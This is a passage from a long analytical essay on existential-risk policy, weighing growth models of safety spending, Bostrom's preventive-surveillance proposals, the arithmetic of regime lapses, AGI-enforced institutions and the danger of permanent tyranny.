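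The result does not count against slowing only the dangerous work, which is a different policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models an AI developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the same development path it would otherwise have taken. In the paper's scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%.

The 8% figure applies when safety research is only just productive enough to meet the scenario's limits on risk and delay. The inputs are forecasters' judgments, not measurements. A pause without safety research would achieve much less, because existing systems would remain dangerous throughout.

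Speed can also be dangerous in itself. Suppose that, at today's pace, existing technologies will add 0.2 to the cumulative hazard and introducing new ones will add 0.05, and that doubling the pace halves the first figure and doubles the second. The safest pace is then twice today's, which lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.2. If the two figures were swapped, the safest pace would be half today's. In the abstract of the newest version of their paper, from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high. This is compatible with slowing down, since half of today's rate is also positive.

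### What the later version implies about permanence

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then let society give up some potential consumption for safety, including by banning risky kinds of production. They assume that advances in technology always make the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. In their simulation, doubling technology doubles the annual risk of existential catastrophe, and halving the share of potential output that people consume cuts the risk to a quarter. The simulated risk is about 0.1% a year today, rises until roughly 2049 and then falls, giving humanity a 65% chance of long-run survival. Advancing technology by ten years at once today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

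According to their equations, keeping risk low in 2349 would mean consuming only about 2.5% of what technology allowed, though this would still be about 17 times as much as people consume today. The hazard would be about 0.045% a year. If people stopped making sacrifices for safety, it would jump to about 0.7 a year, an even chance of catastrophe within twelve months. In this world prevention is permanent, and abandoning it becomes more dangerous every year.

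That follows largely from the assumption that technology always adds danger. In a more general version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove that the share given up for safety approaches 100% unless technology itself lowers the hazard fast enough. With a γ of 1.5, each doubling of technology would have to cut the hazard by at least 29% with policy unchanged. Inventions that close vulnerabilities could do this, so growth models do not settle whether the need for prevention can end.

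### Thorstad's objections

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best for the time of perils hypothesis, but he doubts that consumption drives most existential risk. Consumption drives climate change, but engineered pandemics and dangerous AI come from advances in technology, which a society could make without consuming much more. He adds that results about consumption need not hold for technology, which is used to produce both consumption and safety in Aschenbrenner's model.

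The later version largely answers this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. But it still assumes that giving up consumption can reduce the hazard faster than technology raises it. If that is false, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion over a decade would cut that decade's existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85%. This suggests that the first precautions are cheap, but it is little evidence of what it would cost to stop the last few attackers in a world like "easy nukes".

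Thorstad also points out that safety technology can be dangerous. More workers cannot protect the Earth from a large asteroid without technology to deflect it, but that technology could also steer an asteroid towards the Earth. He cites Ord's view that developing it would be a bad idea. The later version only partly addresses this problem. It allows new technologies to have any mixture of good and bad effects, but even its general form assumes that a greater sacrifice for safety never increases the hazard. Government spending on deflection research, or on defensive work with dangerous pathogens, could violate that assumption.

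His remaining objection is that societies may not choose the best policy. Safety is a global public good, so every country benefits from it whether or not it has paid, and each would prefer that others pay. Short election cycles and common errors of judgment make the problem worse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that impatience alone need not prevent survival, but their model has a single planner for the whole world, so it leaves out free-riding between countries. They acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusions.

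The simulation gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose the world has 25 equal countries, and each counts only the benefit to its own people when it decides how much to give up for safety. Each country then values safety at 4% of its worth to the world. With the other parameters unchanged, serious sacrifices begin about 145 years from now instead of 25, the hazard peaks at about 2% a year instead of 0.18%, and humanity's chance of long-run survival falls from 65% to about 1%. Real countries cooperate to some extent, so the actual figures might lie anywhere between these two cases.

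Rivalry between countries could be a worse problem than neglect of safety. A comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* argues that fear of conquest can drive countries to develop dangerous technology however rich they become. Greater wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more safety. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) raises the possibility that modern economies are systematically better at producing dangerous capabilities than at producing the safeguards to control them.

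Current spending gives little sign that policy is close to optimal. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, about 5% of workers produce safety today. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reasonably consider this a large underestimate of safety spending in their sense, since it leaves out the cost of regulation and efforts that also serve other purposes. But this omitted spending would have to be tens of thousands of times Ord's figure to bring the total to 5%. Growth will make prevention more affordable, but governments will still have to agree on who pays for it.

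## What a preventive regime must achieve, and how often it may fail

Bostrom's combination of preventive policing and global governance has two requirements. The police in every country must stop even people who don't care about punishment, with extremely high reliability. Some international institution must also secure cooperation even from states that would gain a lot by breaking an agreement or never signing it.

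Both requirements are narrower than they may sound. The policing has to work against acts that almost everybody condemns, such as destroying a city, but not against tax evasion or dissent. The global institution has to prevent wars between great powers and races to build weapons of mass destruction, but it could leave most other matters to national governments. In theory, a world government would be unnecessary if one superpower could impose controls on everybody else in an emergency. It is unclear whether anyone could confine such powers to these purposes.

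### Why secrecy, material controls and deterrence fall short

Bostrom thinks that gentler measures work against some dangers but not in general. Secrecy, for example, fails once somebody rediscovers or publishes a dangerous method, as in his "easy nukes" scenario. If 100 people know the method and each has a 1% chance of revealing it, it has a 37% chance of staying secret. If 1,000 people know it, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

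The record of official secrecy is not encouraging. American law classifies nuclear weapon design information no matter who produces it, but several US agencies failed to stop the publication of strong encryption methods in the 1970s and 1980s. When scientists debated whether to withhold some bird flu results, the debate may have drawn more attention to the results than publication would have. Bostrom admits that this record could mislead us, since we don't hear about the secrets that were kept.

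Controls on materials work for real nuclear weapons but not for "easy nukes", which could be made from common materials. Deterrence fails against the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves, even if the police catch every attacker afterwards.

These measures could still reduce the hazard considerably. In the running example, hiding the method from nine out of ten capable people would cut it tenfold, if the remaining tenth were no more dangerous than the others. A 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years requires a 210-fold cut, so something else would have to stop most of the remaining attempts.

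### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines that everybody wears a "freedom tag" (a deliberately Orwellian name) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer's hands are doing and which objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, an officer at a monitoring station watches the video and can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send a drone or a police team. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. People may take off the tag only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

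Ordinary citizens could do some of the checking. In one variation, the software sends an anonymized version of a suspicious video to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten of them think it needs investigation.

How well such a system could work depends on the weapon. The police need time to arrive, so they have a much better chance against an attack that takes a year to prepare than against one that takes an afternoon. The preparations also have to be visible and look different from permitted activities. A laboratory worker growing a dangerous virus might look exactly like a colleague growing a harmless one.

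Bostrom calculates that monitoring everybody would cost less than 1% of world GDP at about $140 per person per year. For eight billion people, that comes to $1.12 trillion a year, which is less than 1% if world GDP is above $112 trillion. The $140 is a price at which the system would be affordable, not an estimate of what it would cost. He thinks that at this price the system might save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. He also estimates that countries spent well over $10 trillion (in 2018 dollars) on nuclear arms during the Cold War, which would pay for about nine years of monitoring at that price.

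Human attention may be scarcer than money. If the software wrongly flags each person just once a year, officers would have to check 22 million alerts a day. If each officer could check 100 a day, about 220,000 would have to be on duty every day. Almost none of the alerts would be real. In the running example, successful attacks would occur about once every 450 years without policing. If one in ten serious attempts would succeed, there would be one attempt every 45 years, and nearly every officer would retire without having handled one.

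For the same reason, nobody could learn from experience how good the system was. To show with 95% confidence that the police miss fewer than 1% of attempts, they would have to stop about 300 in a row, which would take more than 13,000 years. Realistic drills would provide evidence much sooner, but only about kinds of attack that somebody had thought of.

### The hazard that remains

A working regime will miss some attackers, and from time to time it may stop working altogether because of a war, a coup, a budget cut or a computer failure. Let *c* be the share of otherwise successful attempts that a working regime stops, and let *u* be the share of time it spends in lapse. (In the earlier formula for devastation, *c* had a different meaning.) If the hazard returns to its original level *h*₀ during a lapse, the average hazard is

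h = (1 − u)(1 − c)h₀ + u·h₀

The first term is the hazard from attackers who get past the working regime, and the second is the hazard from lapses.

Suppose a regime stops 99% of attempts and lapses for five years after every 200 working years, so that *u* is 5/205, or 2.4%. These figures are illustrative, like the running example's *h*₀ of 0.00223 a year. The result is

h ≈ 0.0000218 + 0.0000544 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year,

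or 0.76% per century. Lapses take up only one year in 41 but account for more than 70% of the remaining hazard. The next table shows what happens when the police or the institutions improve.

| Share of attempts stopped | Lapses | Risk per century | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Five years after every 200 | 2.7% | 7% |
| 99% | Five years after every 200 | 0.76% | 47% |
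| 99.9% | Five years after every 200 | 0.56% | 57% |
| 99% | One month after every 200 years | 0.23% | 79% |
| 99% | None | 0.22% | 80% |
| 99.98% | Five years after every 22,000 | 0.01% | 99% |

Better policing soon stops helping much if the lapses continue. Raising the share of attackers stopped from 99% to 99.9% cuts the number missed to a tenth, but it lowers the total risk by only about a quarter. Shortening the lapses from five years to a month lowers the total risk by more than two thirds.

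The combined failure rate, meaning the share of the original hazard that remains, is 1 − *c*(1 − *u*). In the first calculation it is 3.4%, or about 1 in 29. Lowering the risk to 0.01% per century requires a rate of about 1 in 2,200. If missed attackers and lapses each accounted for half of that rate, the regime could miss only one attempt in about 4,500 and be out of action for an average of two hours a year.

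The 99% regime with five-year lapses would be good enough as a transitional measure, since humanity would have a better than 99% chance of surviving a century. If the same regime had to be permanent, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 10,000 years.

The formula probably underestimates the risk from lapses. Wars and revolutions that bring down a regime also make people desperate, and plotters who had been waiting for an opportunity would act at once. If the hazard during lapses were twice *h*₀, the risk per century in the first calculation would rise from 0.76% to 1.3%. Attackers could also try to cause a lapse, for example by sabotaging the monitoring network, in which case the timing of attacks and lapses would not be independent.

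### When more people become capable

The original hazard is proportional to the number of capable people, so a regime must become more reliable as that number grows. In the table, the target stays at 0.01% per century, and each capable person has the running example's yearly chance of 2.23 in a billion. The last column shows how much lapse time the target would allow if the police never missed anyone while the regime was working.

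| Capable people | Hazard without a regime | Highest combined failure rate | Total lapse time allowed per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.00223 a year | 1 in 2,200 | 16 days |
| 10 million | 0.0223 a year | 1 in 22,000 | 39 hours |
| 100 million | 0.223 a year | 1 in 220,000 | 4 hours |
| 8 billion | 18 a year | 1 in 18 million | 3 minutes |

The last row describes something like "easy nukes" with an existential weapon, where the first catastrophe would occur about three weeks after policing stopped. The lower rows may overstate the risk, because Righetti's estimates suggest that newly capable people are less likely to attack than trained specialists. Still, a regime must fail less often as more people become capable. If their number doubled every decade, the regime would have to halve its combined failure rate each decade to keep the risk constant.

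When the hazard is very high, the number of lapses matters more than their length. With 100 million capable people, humanity would have a 33% chance of surviving a single five-year lapse. Shortening the lapse to four years would raise this only to 41%.

Similar arithmetic explains why Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to go without controls. The regime would never cover the capable people who live there, and would-be attackers elsewhere could move there. If the country contained 1% of the running example's million capable people, they would add 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the hazard, about as much as all the attackers a 99% effective regime would miss elsewhere. Even with perfect policing everywhere else, the target of 0.01% per century would allow no more than about 450 capable people in total in countries outside the regime.

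Such a country might be admirable in other ways, and might refuse because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, though it would put everyone else in much greater danger. Good policing at home does not automatically make states cooperate. He points out that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Stronger control at home could therefore make the world more dangerous if countries still had no reliable way to settle disputes.

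### Targeted controls

The Panopticon watches everybody to find a few people, and much less surveillance may be enough to find them. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Laboratories can vet their staff. Bostrom also suggests licences for amateur biologists, better tracking of important equipment, closer monitoring of scientists at work, and better systems for whistleblowers. In 2019 he wrote that it might be prudent to start with partial measures like these.

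The main weakness of controls such as DNA screening is that attackers can go around them. Suppose 90% of attackers would have to order DNA from a company, and screening would stop 95% of those orders. Screening would then stop 85.5% of all attempts. Even perfect screening would stop only 90%, because the other attackers have their own machines or don't need new DNA. If laboratory vetting stopped half of the people who got past the screening, the two measures together would stop about 93%. That assumes the measures fail independently, but a trusted scientist with a DNA synthesis machine in the laboratory might get past both.

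If these measures never lapsed, stopping 93% of attempts would reduce the risk in the running example to 1.6% per century. That is easily good enough if the regime has to last only a century. Over 10,000 years, the same measures would leave a 20% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The argument for watching everybody is therefore much weaker if the vulnerability will close soon.

Targeted controls work only if the weapon requires something unusual. If an attacker could use ordinary kitchen equipment, there would be no suppliers to regulate and no laboratories to inspect. Bostrom mentions an intermediate option in which only people on a list "of heightened concern" wear tags, or are merely barred from buying certain equipment. The list would need to include nearly all future attackers. If half of them gave no earlier sign of danger, even perfect surveillance of the people on the list could stop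 at most half of the attacks.

### A system on standby

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a vulnerability to appear and still have time to build the system it requires. A reliable Panopticon would take many years to build, but somebody might explain online how to turn a laboratory result into a weapon only a week after the result is published. International agreement could take even longer. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, but decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. He does, however, count the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as a success.

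He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. Building early helps most against the most dangerous technologies. Suppose his biological agent appeared, with the 13% yearly chance of devastation used earlier. If a surveillance system took ten years to build, there would be a 75% chance of devastation in the meantime. If officials could switch on an existing system within a week, the chance would be about 0.3%.

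Those figures apply only if somebody notices the vulnerability before anyone uses it. An attacker who discovered the method before anyone else did could act while the system was still off. An unused system may also have undetected faults. Regular exercises would help, but testing the whole system would mean watching everybody, which standby is supposed to avoid. Bostrom accepts that merely having the system would make oppression more likely, because the next government could switch it on for its own purposes.

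### Surveillance that reveals less

A surveillance system can limit what its operators see. Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before the system can operate, and each decision-maker sees only the information needed for their decision. Cryptographers have already developed methods of this kind. For example, police can compare encrypted lists of the phones near several crime scenes and learn only which numbers appear on every list, without seeing the thousands of others.

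Requiring permission from several parties can make a regime less effective. Suppose five bodies each hold part of a key, and each is unavailable or wrongly refuses 1% of the time. If all five must agree, the police will fail to get access in 4.9% of genuine emergencies. That alone is more than a hundred times the failure rate the 0.01% target allows. If any three are enough, access fails only once in about 100,000 emergencies, and an abuser would still have to corrupt three bodies. A good design can therefore be both reliable and hard to abuse, but only if the five bodies are independent. If one government appoints the heads of all five, splitting the key adds very little protection.

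Nielsen has a more ambitious goal, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". It would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as those people have today, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they apply and practical safeguards elsewhere, rather than a mathematical theorem about the real world.

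He is hopeful because surveillance organizations have hardly tried to do this. Most operate with little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among people with different motives, and face no effective competition. Changing any of these could prevent some of the worst abuses. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know. He writes that Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about the average citizen.

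That comparison is only mildly reassuring, because a security regime would need the power to arrest people, which Apple lacks, and nobody could opt out of it the way Apple's customers can buy a different phone. Nielsen is very reluctant to accept anything like the Panopticon. He suspects that there are alternatives, but leaves the design of a beneficial system to future work.

Privacy-preserving designs are also hard to audit. Software that searches for dangerous activity needs a description of what to look for, and for a cheap weapon that description might be enough to build one. Keeping it secret makes it hard for outsiders to check that the software is searching only for weapons and not for, say, the government's opponents. An independent inspector could examine the description, but might then learn how to make the weapon.

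### How long institutions last

By historical standards, 200 working years followed by a five-year lapse would be quite good. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years. The United States has had the same constitution since 1789, but during the Civil War its government lost control of much of the country for about four years. If we count that as the only lapse, *u* is 1.7%, close to the example's 2.4%. The US constitution is unusually long-lived, so most states would do worse.

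A state can lose control of its weapons before it collapses. Bostrom notes that the plotters in the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 at one point held all three briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch. The coup failed within days, and nobody launched a nuclear weapon. A lapse that short would be a minor problem in the running example, but it would be long enough to end civilization if billions of people had an existential weapon.

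Treaties can remain in force while failing to achieve their purpose. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, while secretly running a very large biological weapons programme. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019. These few famous cases can't provide a reliable failure rate, but they show that a treaty's age is a poor measure of *u*, since a lapse may go unnoticed for years.

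If a regime had the same chance of collapsing every year and lasted 200 years on average, it would have a 0.7% chance of lasting 1,000 years. But security doesn't require an unbroken regime, because a successor could take over the monitoring after a revolution, just as new governments usually keep the power stations running. If the handover took one month instead of five years, monitoring would lapse 0.04% of the time. That is within the allowance for a risk of 0.01% per century, but only if the police missed almost nobody between lapses.

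Backup systems would also help. If two regimes each lapsed 2.4% of the time, independently, both would be down about 0.06% of the time. But a world war could easily bring down both, so the true figure would probably be higher. And if each regime had to be able to stop attackers alone, people would have two surveillance systems to worry about.

### Institutions maintained by AI

Human institutions fail partly because their founders die and the next generation wants something else. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that institutions could avoid this kind of failure with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can.

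Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarizes how this might work if one country, company or alliance dominated the world. The dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI to understand it and to have the goal of enforcing it. The AGI either runs the country or settles disputes about what the constitution means, while every military and police robot obeys the constitution and stops anyone from building robots that don't. The dominant power stores copies of the AGI in many places so no single disaster can destroy it. As the working versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

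Keeping the copies accurate is the easy part. Suppose the AGI consists of ten trillion bits, and each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. If computers compare nine copies every year and reset each bit to the majority value, the chance that any bit ever goes wrong in a majority of copies is about one in a million over a billion years. A longer period would need only a few more copies. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that someone or some machine keeps making the repairs.

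Two countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty without either of them dominating the world. They would need a way to verify that all military and police AI systems on both sides were loyal to the treaty. Forethought considers this possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AGI's goals from its inner workings. Shulman's comment about AI police enforcing treaties for billions of years, quoted on the EA Forum, refers to this sort of arrangement. He expects the world to keep "bouncing around" until it reaches some stable situation. Extinction is also a stable situation, though, so humanity would first have to survive the unstable period.

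The argument makes large assumptions. Someone must build AGI and give it exactly the intended goals. If the founders make a mistake, every copy will contain it, and comparing later versions with the original will preserve it. The system must also withstand intelligent opponents, who, unlike random errors, can look for weaknesses, and outside powers must be unable to overthrow it. Forethought expects new inventions to stop upsetting plans once civilization has discovered nearly everything it can, but until then the AGI may have to apply its constitution to weapons that nobody had imagined when the founders wrote it.

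Forethought is confident only that AGI-enforced institutions and the other developments it discusses are likely enough to matter, not that they will happen. Cold Takes used the idea of societies stable for billions of years in its argument about this century, but its post *Weak point in “most important century”* concedes that the discussion of that idea was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no detailed technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* later gave a much fuller argument. But no experiment can test a claim about billions of years, and the calculation about copying errors is convincing only because it leaves out people.

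An AI regime that never lapsed but stopped only 99% of attempts would still leave a risk of 0.22% per century in the running example, 22 times the target. To justify Shulman's timescale, AI would also have to be extraordinarily good at detecting attempts. It might be, since it could monitor every alert without losing focus, and millions of copies could work at once.

Handing enforcement to AI would also replace the state risk of human policing, which adds up every year, with a one-time risk of an irreversible mistake in the handover. If the founders had a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake, humanity's chance of long-run survival could be at most 90%. That might still be better than the 47% chance of lasting 10,000 years under the human regime described above. But if a human regime had to last only a century, its risk would be below 1%, and the founders would have no good reason to take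 a 10% risk to replace it.

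## Weighing the danger that the regime itself cannot be undone

A regime that breaks down every two centuries lets some attackers through, but each breakdown also gives people a chance to get rid of a bad government. A security regime works best when it is hard to evade, hard to overthrow and the same in every country, and a tyrant would want the same features. A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, so its probability belongs in the hazard rate along with the risk from attackers.

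The weapon can make a bad government harder to remove. Suppose the vulnerability will never close and the government has become cruel. In the running example, a revolution that stopped all policing for five years would carry a 1.1% risk of existential catastrophe, which many people would accept to be free. If 100 million people could use the weapon, the risk would be 67%, and even the government's worst enemies might choose to leave it in power. Rulers would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, and outsiders could hardly check their claims if the details of the weapon were secret.

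*Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, examines how a totalitarian government, which demands complete obedience from everyone, might last for many millennia or forever. So far, all such governments have fallen or changed because of foreign rivals, resistance at home, or trouble over succession. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 76.

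A global security regime could remove all three obstacles through the same features that make it protective. If it covers every country so that attackers have nowhere to hide, it has no foreign rivals. Surveillance that finds people planning an attack can also find people planning a revolution. AI enforcement that prevents lapses when leaders die could also help a dictatorship survive those deaths, when it is often weakest. 80,000 Hours adds that new technology could help resistance movements too, for example by making it easier to share information, though this would be less useful if the police could read everything.

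### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom accepts much of this. He calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for many years, but that would be little evidence of what the next government would do. The system would also be hard to dismantle, and too powerful in the hands of somebody who panicked, wished people harm or trusted their own judgment too much.

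Bostrom also warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured such a government, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. People would have no other country to compare with their own, as East Germans did when they watched West German television.

Surveillance can do harm even without a tyrant. Bostrom notes that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everyone, and that people who think everything they say is on record might become cautious and conventional. He also considers what governments might do if they couldn't watch everyone, such as imprisoning anybody who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of destroying a city. He thinks that after "easy nukes" had destroyed several cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for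 every real plotter. If the apocalyptic residual contained 8,000 people, catching them all this way would also mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people.

Bostrom weighs these dangers against possible benefits beyond preventing catastrophe, including less crime, fewer wars and lower military spending. But losing those benefits is reversible, unlike falling into a permanent tyranny.

### Caplan's estimates

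In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand (recounted on his blog, Econlib, 2008). He admitted that this involved a lot of guesswork. A database of risk estimates compiled by Michael Aird lists Caplan's estimates under different conditions. The last column of the table spreads each estimate evenly over the thousand years.

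| Condition | Chance that a lasting totalitarian world government emerges within 1,000 years | Chances per 100,000 each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5.1 |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% | 29 |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents remain free to choose | 3% | 3.0 |
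| Genetic screening becomes cheap and accurate, and governments regulate it extensively | 10% | 11 |

Caplan thinks the danger is 250 times as high if the world unites under one government as it is if the number of countries does not fall. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply about a 20% chance of unification, and nearly all of his 5% overall estimate would come from it. Unification would not necessarily cause all the extra risk, because his 25% estimate for a united world includes cases where a regime that is already totalitarian conquers every other country. A voluntary federation might be much safer.

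In an earlier post on Econlib (2005), Caplan noted that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long and asked whether this was inherent or accidental. If it was partly an accident, the short lives of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are less reassuring. He worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could be used to justify a world government, and that uniting against threats to humanity might be more dangerous than the threats themselves. He argues that history shows the value of moderation and inaction, since many countries that did nothing about poverty grew rich while some that waged "total war" on it starved. That lesson applies poorly to a weapon that could end civilization, because a civilization that ignored its vulnerability might not get the chance to change its policy later, as a country that neglects poverty can.

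80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. One input is a 5% chance that a dictator who tried to make their rule permanent would succeed, if permanent rule were technically possible. The organization is very unsure of all its inputs, and its estimate is low partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist. If a security regime had already made resistance much harder, the estimate should be higher.

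### Objections from liberty and government failure

In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that Bostrom wrote too little about the drawbacks of stronger government. He points out that a large literature covers both the benefits and the problems of more government, and argues that if Bostrom is going to look for new benefits in imagined futures, somebody should also look for new dangers there. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", since it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more government against those that would justify less.

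Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says nobody has shown him data with such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons on an index of lethality and found nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles about equally lethal per dollar. Heavier weapons also needed large support teams, and Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do. This is good evidence against the claim that the danger is already growing steadily, but much weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, because in his "easy nukes" scenario the data would also have shown no trend until somebody discovered the easy method.

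*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that Bostrom's global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall. States caused the human-made events that came closest to his threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's population, and communist governments in China and the Soviet Union probably killed tens of millions of their own people. A world government might prevent wars between countries but could still carry out massacres, and civil wars have been among the deadliest conflicts in history.

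According to the essay, even a government that sincerely wanted to protect humanity would have reasons to behave badly. It would need to stay in power to do its job, so it would want to crush dissent and find scapegoats for its failures. It would also want better weapons than its opponents, so it might search for black balls itself. The AI system that watched everybody would be dangerous too, especially if it could send armed police.

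New industries create new centres of power, so the government might also suppress innovation that had nothing to do with weapons. If officials slowed research on vaccines, air disinfection or anything else that might close the vulnerability, they could make a transitional regime permanent. Even well-meaning officials might, out of caution, ban protective research because it uses dangerous pathogens, and nobody could prove that the research would have succeeded.

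The essay's other main objection is that a government able to forbid something may still choose not to. Bostrom writes that effective global governance would make some coordination problems trivial, because the authority could simply forbid states to use the weapon. But governments could tax pollution within their own borders, and many subsidize fossil fuels instead. A world government could spread the cost of such subsidies over billions more people, each of whom would have less reason to notice and object.

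These arguments show that a global regime could go badly wrong, but not that it would increase total risk. States have killed enormous numbers of people without causing an existential catastrophe, and the essay doesn't compare the probability of permanent tyranny with the probability of a successful attack. A commenter pointed out that Bostrom does discuss the dangers of surveillance and world government. The author admitted that some of the wording was loose and agreed that Bostrom offers only one consideration in favour of such a regime, but still denied that a very dangerous biological technology would make mass surveillance necessary.

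### Building a safer regime

Bostrom replies that a careful surveillance project could reduce the risk of totalitarianism if it prevented a worse project. Governments that act in a crisis have less time to design safeguards and face less opposition. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The response to the loss of a whole city might be much more extreme.

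This justifies building early only if the panic is likely enough. Suppose a careful project has a 2% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, and a panicked one has a 10% chance. If the careful project always prevents a panicked one, it lowers the risk of tyranny only if, without it, the chance of a panicked project would be above 20%. If it prevents a panicked project only half the time, that chance has to be above 40%. A frightened government might well keep the careful project's cameras and remove its safeguards, and the early work would then have saved that government years in building its own system.

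Sharing control among several independent bodies, as in Bostrom's "structured transparency", is another way to reduce the danger. Rival countries would probably share control more safely than departments of one government, because no single leader could replace them all. A treaty between independent countries also looks better than a world state on Caplan's figures. But countries independent enough to check each other could also leave the treaty, and even one departure might make the protection fail if the weapon were cheap enough.

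Since Bostrom's argument supports only narrow controls, the permanent part of a regime could be a ban on weapons of mass destruction, with everything else left to ordinary politics. People could still change their taxes, religions, borders and leaders.

A narrow ban may still require broad powers. Cameras installed to detect weapons also record everything else in the room. As technology changes, somebody has to decide what counts as a forbidden weapon, and they could stretch the definition to include encryption or an opposition party's printing press. A safe design therefore has to limit what officials can do with the system as well as what they are supposed to use it for.

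### The lock-in paradox

The philosopher William MacAskill fears value lock-in, which he defines as an event that makes one value system, or one set of them, persist for an extremely long time (quoted in Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*). A world government is one of his examples. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that values would face much less pressure to change if the whole world came to share them (quoted by Hanson in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*). He wants humanity to keep its options open, prevent even smaller lock-ins, and perhaps spend many centuries on a "long reflection" before doing anything irreversible.

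But a world that leaves everything open can lose its openness to the first group strong enough to seize control, or to the first person who uses a cheap weapon. To keep the future open, people may therefore have to lock in some institutions and ideas, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox. Germany's constitution does this on a small scale by forbidding amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Voters can still change almost everything else, and later voters keep the ability to make their own changes.

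The paradox doesn't justify every permanent institution. A permanent ban on a weapon that could kill everybody removes one option and protects nearly all the others. A permanent government that can decide which ideas are dangerous might prevent the same attack, but it would close off many more possibilities. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (Crooked Timber, 2023) quotes MacAskill's advice that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push towards values that are open-minded and morally exploratory, but complains that he pays too little attention to individual conscience. That criticism matters for a security regime because moral progress has often begun with a few people whom the majority considered dangerous.

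People may have to choose soon. Forethought argued in 2025 that several events fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes could have extremely persistent effects, and that these effects would be predictable enough to be worth influencing. Examples include AI-enforced institutions and an extreme concentration of power. If so, events this century other than extinction could also permanently decide how the future goes.

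That essay's series, Forethought's *Better Futures*, also discusses "lock-in escape velocity". The phrase is modelled on the idea that a person could live indefinitely if medicine kept adding years faster than they used them up. A government could last in the same way if each period in power gave it the means to survive the next. A regime that could survive only fifty years with its original technology might therefore be more dangerous than it looks. To keep options open, the series recommends preventing autocracy after artificial general intelligence arrives and making some commitments explicitly temporary.

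### Balancing attack against tyranny

Tighter control usually lowers the risk of attack and raises the risk of tyranny. Let *x* be the tightness of control, A(x) the yearly risk from attack, and T(x) the yearly risk that the regime becomes a permanent tyranny. The total hazard is

h(x) = A(x) + T(x)

and at its lowest point the two changes balance:

−A′(x) = T′(x)

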